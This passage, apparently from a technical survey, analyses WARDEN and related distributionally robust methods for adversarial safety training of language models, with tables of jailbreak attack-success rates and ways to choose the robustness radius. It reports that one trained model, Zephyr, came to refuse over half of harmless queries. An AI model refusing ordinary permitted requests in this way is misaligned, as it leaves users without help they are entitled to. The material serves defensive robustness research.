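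Researchers can also trade average loss against worst-case loss within a single reply. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) build f-divergence sets over the losses of spans within a model's response in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, to emphasize the difficult steps of a solution. This raised scores by 4.4 points on MATH-500, a mathematics test, over the same method without the sets, and by 2.7 points on a coding test.

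### WARDEN

For safety training, the most direct test of the radius comes from WARDEN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. It builds on three existing methods: CAT and CAPO, which perturb token embeddings, and MixAT, which adds text attacks. The base method attacks each harmful prompt in the batch as usual and computes its loss L_i. WARDEN changes only how training combines these losses. Instead of averaging them, it minimizes

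λκ + (λ + τ₀) log((1/n) Σ_i exp(L_i/(λ + τ₀)))

This expression is the dual of a KL ball of radius κ with a small extra penalty τ₀ per nat. The temperature is λ + τ₀, so it cannot fall below τ₀, which prevents division by zero. In the learned version, λ starts at 5 and gradient steps update it along with the model. The solved version finds the best λ for each batch by bisection, which is easy because the expression is convex in λ.

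The table shows the average success rate of four kinds of attack (plain requests, human-written attacks and two automated searches) and the share of simple, harmless queries the model answered.

| Model and base method | Attack success: base | Learned λ | Solved λ | Harmless answered: base | Learned λ | Solved λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
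| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% | 65% | 100% |

For MixAT, Zhang and colleagues tested only the learned version. Attack success fell from 1.3 percent to zero on Zephyr and from 3.1 to 1.3 percent on Llama-3, and both models answered every harmless query.

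The clearest gain was on Mistral with CAPO, where the base method had left the most failures. All four kinds of attack succeeded less often, and the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 67.5 to 32.5 percent. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same.

On Zephyr, the same change made the model refuse more than half of the harmless queries, so part of its lower attack success may reflect a greater tendency to refuse. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by less than two points. Xhonneux and colleagues had warned that a model can do well on such tests and still refuse most requests in conversation, because standard versions of the tests don't use the chat format.

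The ambiguity set may help explain the refusals, because WARDEN's adversary can raise the weight of hard harmful prompts but never the weight of a harmless prompt that the defender refuses. CAT at least has a separate loss on ordinary conversations, which CAPO lacks. This can't be the full explanation, since Mistral with CAPO remained helpful and Llama-3 with CAT did not.

The tests used only 40 harmful behaviours and 40 harmless queries, so one item is worth 2.5 points in most columns. Zephyr's fall from 97.5 to 47.5 percent amounts to 20 queries and Llama-3's fall to 65 percent amounts to 14, both too many to be chance. Smaller gaps are less certain, because two Llama-3 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, both trained with CAT, differed by about as much as many of the gains in the table. The publicly released model had 1.3 percent attack success and answered 85 percent of harmless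 queries, while their own retrained version had 6.3 percent attack success and answered all the harmless queries.

Zhang and colleagues varied the radius κ on Mistral with CAPO. Attack success was lowest near κ = 0.1 and rose again at larger values, while helpfulness stayed fairly stable. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to a mild adversary, which can give a single example in a batch of 64 at most about 10 percent of the weight. In the running example, this adversary would raise the loss from 0.033 to 0.078. The hostile mix would fall outside the ball because its divergence is 0.20 nats.

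Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger radii put too much emphasis on a few examples. The number of examples that matter in a step can be counted as n exp(−κ), the exponential of the entropy of the weights, where n is the batch size and κ is the radius. For a batch of 64, this is 58 at a radius of 0.1 nats, 29 at 0.8 and about 3 at 3. CAT has fewer examples to reweight, because seven of every eight in its batches of 64 are ordinary conversations, which leaves about eight harmful prompts. The radius that Zhang and colleagues selected varied between models, from 0.05 to 0.8, and was largest for the Llama models trained with CAT.

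The way λ was set during training also mattered. On Mistral with CAPO, attack success was 53.6 percent with λ fixed at 5, 36.9 percent with λ learned from the same starting value, and 20.6 percent with λ solved for each batch. Plain averaging, at 44.1 percent, did better than the fixed λ. The solved λ dropped quickly early in training, which a fixed λ cannot do. One would expect this drop if keeping the same radius requires a lower temperature as losses fall.

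The 17-point gap between the fixed and learned versions is harder to explain. The slope of the objective in λ is κ minus the current divergence, so it never exceeds κ. With the reported learning rate of 0.001 and radius κ of 0.1, a plain gradient step can lower λ by at most 0.0001. In the 360 steps that Xhonneux and colleagues used for CAPO, λ could hardly have fallen below 5. Unless λ rose or the optimizer took larger steps, the two versions were nearly the same method, and much of the gap would be variation between runs.

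### Choosing the radius

Researchers have proposed several ways to choose κ or τ, and they need different information.

| Method | What the developer needs | Main weakness for safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical coverage | The number of samples and a confidence level | Covers sampling error only |
| Held-out attacks | Attacks and harmless queries kept out of training | Covers only the kinds of attack tested |
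| Saved adversaries | Copies of the adversary from throughout training | Misses failures that no copy found |
| Mean–variance calibration | Many retrained models and prompts from p | Rare failures dominate the variance |
| Target for the worst case | The highest acceptable loss | The target itself may be arbitrary |

In the running example, statistical coverage, which sizes the ball to contain the true p with high probability, gave a radius thousands of times too small to include the hostile mix. In the portfolio problem, by contrast, Gotoh and colleagues found that the usual confidence levels gave very conservative solutions. The method can make the radius too small or too large because it uses the amount of data, not the loss or how traffic might change.

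The coverage argument does not hold for a deliberate attacker. Coverage makes it likely that the ball contains p, but an attacker's prompts do not come from p. Sampling error is random, does not depend on what the defender does and shrinks as data accumulate, whereas an attacker chooses prompts after seeing how the defender behaves and has no fewer options when the developer collects more logs.

Liu and colleagues' work on robust overfitting handles sampling error and the attack separately, with a KL limit γ for the first and a Wasserstein limit for the second. The probability that their bound fails contains the factor exp(−γn), where n is the number of samples, so more data permits a smaller γ. Guaranteeing robustness to perturbations of size ε requires training against somewhat larger ones, but they caution that allowing perturbations that are too large may hurt performance on benign data.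 The theory takes ε as given, and ordinary traffic can't show how large an attacker's perturbations will be, however much of it is collected.

Held-out attacks measure robustness directly. Zhang and colleagues chose each radius by balancing robustness and helpfulness on validation data kept separate from the final tests. Comparing settings this way requires a fairly large set of attacks. With 40 attacks, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. To reliably tell a rate of 20 percent from one of 25 percent, a developer would need roughly 1,100 independent attacks for each setting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard training examples does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

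P-DRO tests each defender against adversaries saved during training, which requires no human-written attacks or group labels. This works best when the saved adversaries differ from one another. If the attacker collapsed early onto one pattern, a defender that handles that pattern will score well against all of them.

Mean–variance calibration applies the earlier finding that a little robustness may only slightly worsen average performance. For each robustness setting, Gotoh and colleagues retrain the model on random resamples of the data, then plot the average result against its variance on new data. The developer picks a point beyond which reducing variance would worsen the average too much. Choosing by the average alone can select a setting with no robustness, as it did in their portfolio problem.

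For a language model, the retraining takes a lot of compute, since five temperatures with 25 resamples each would require 125 fine-tuning runs. The variance is also hard to estimate when failures are rare. In the running example, types C and D make up only 1 percent of the prompts but produce 87 percent of the variance. And a frontier estimated from ordinary prompts contains no information about rewordings that ordinary users never send.

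In the last method in the table, the developer sets the highest acceptable loss and looks for the defender that stays below it up to the largest radius. For example, the defender trained on average loss stays below 0.10 up to a radius of about 0.21, and the one trained at τ = 0.2 does so up to 0.41.

Hu and colleagues argue that robust training has to reduce two errors. The training prompts may represent real prompts poorly, and the search may miss bad variants of the training prompts. Changing κ or τ in a KL ball around fixed data does little about the first error. Distributional Adversarial Training addresses it by training on new prompts, which makes the model somewhat less helpful.

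A developer with records of past attacks could also calculate how far each recorded shift lies from p and choose a radius that includes the ones that matter. The hostile mix requires a radius of 0.20 nats, twice the radius that worked best for WARDEN on Mistral. No KL radius is large enough to include rewordings that never occur under p.
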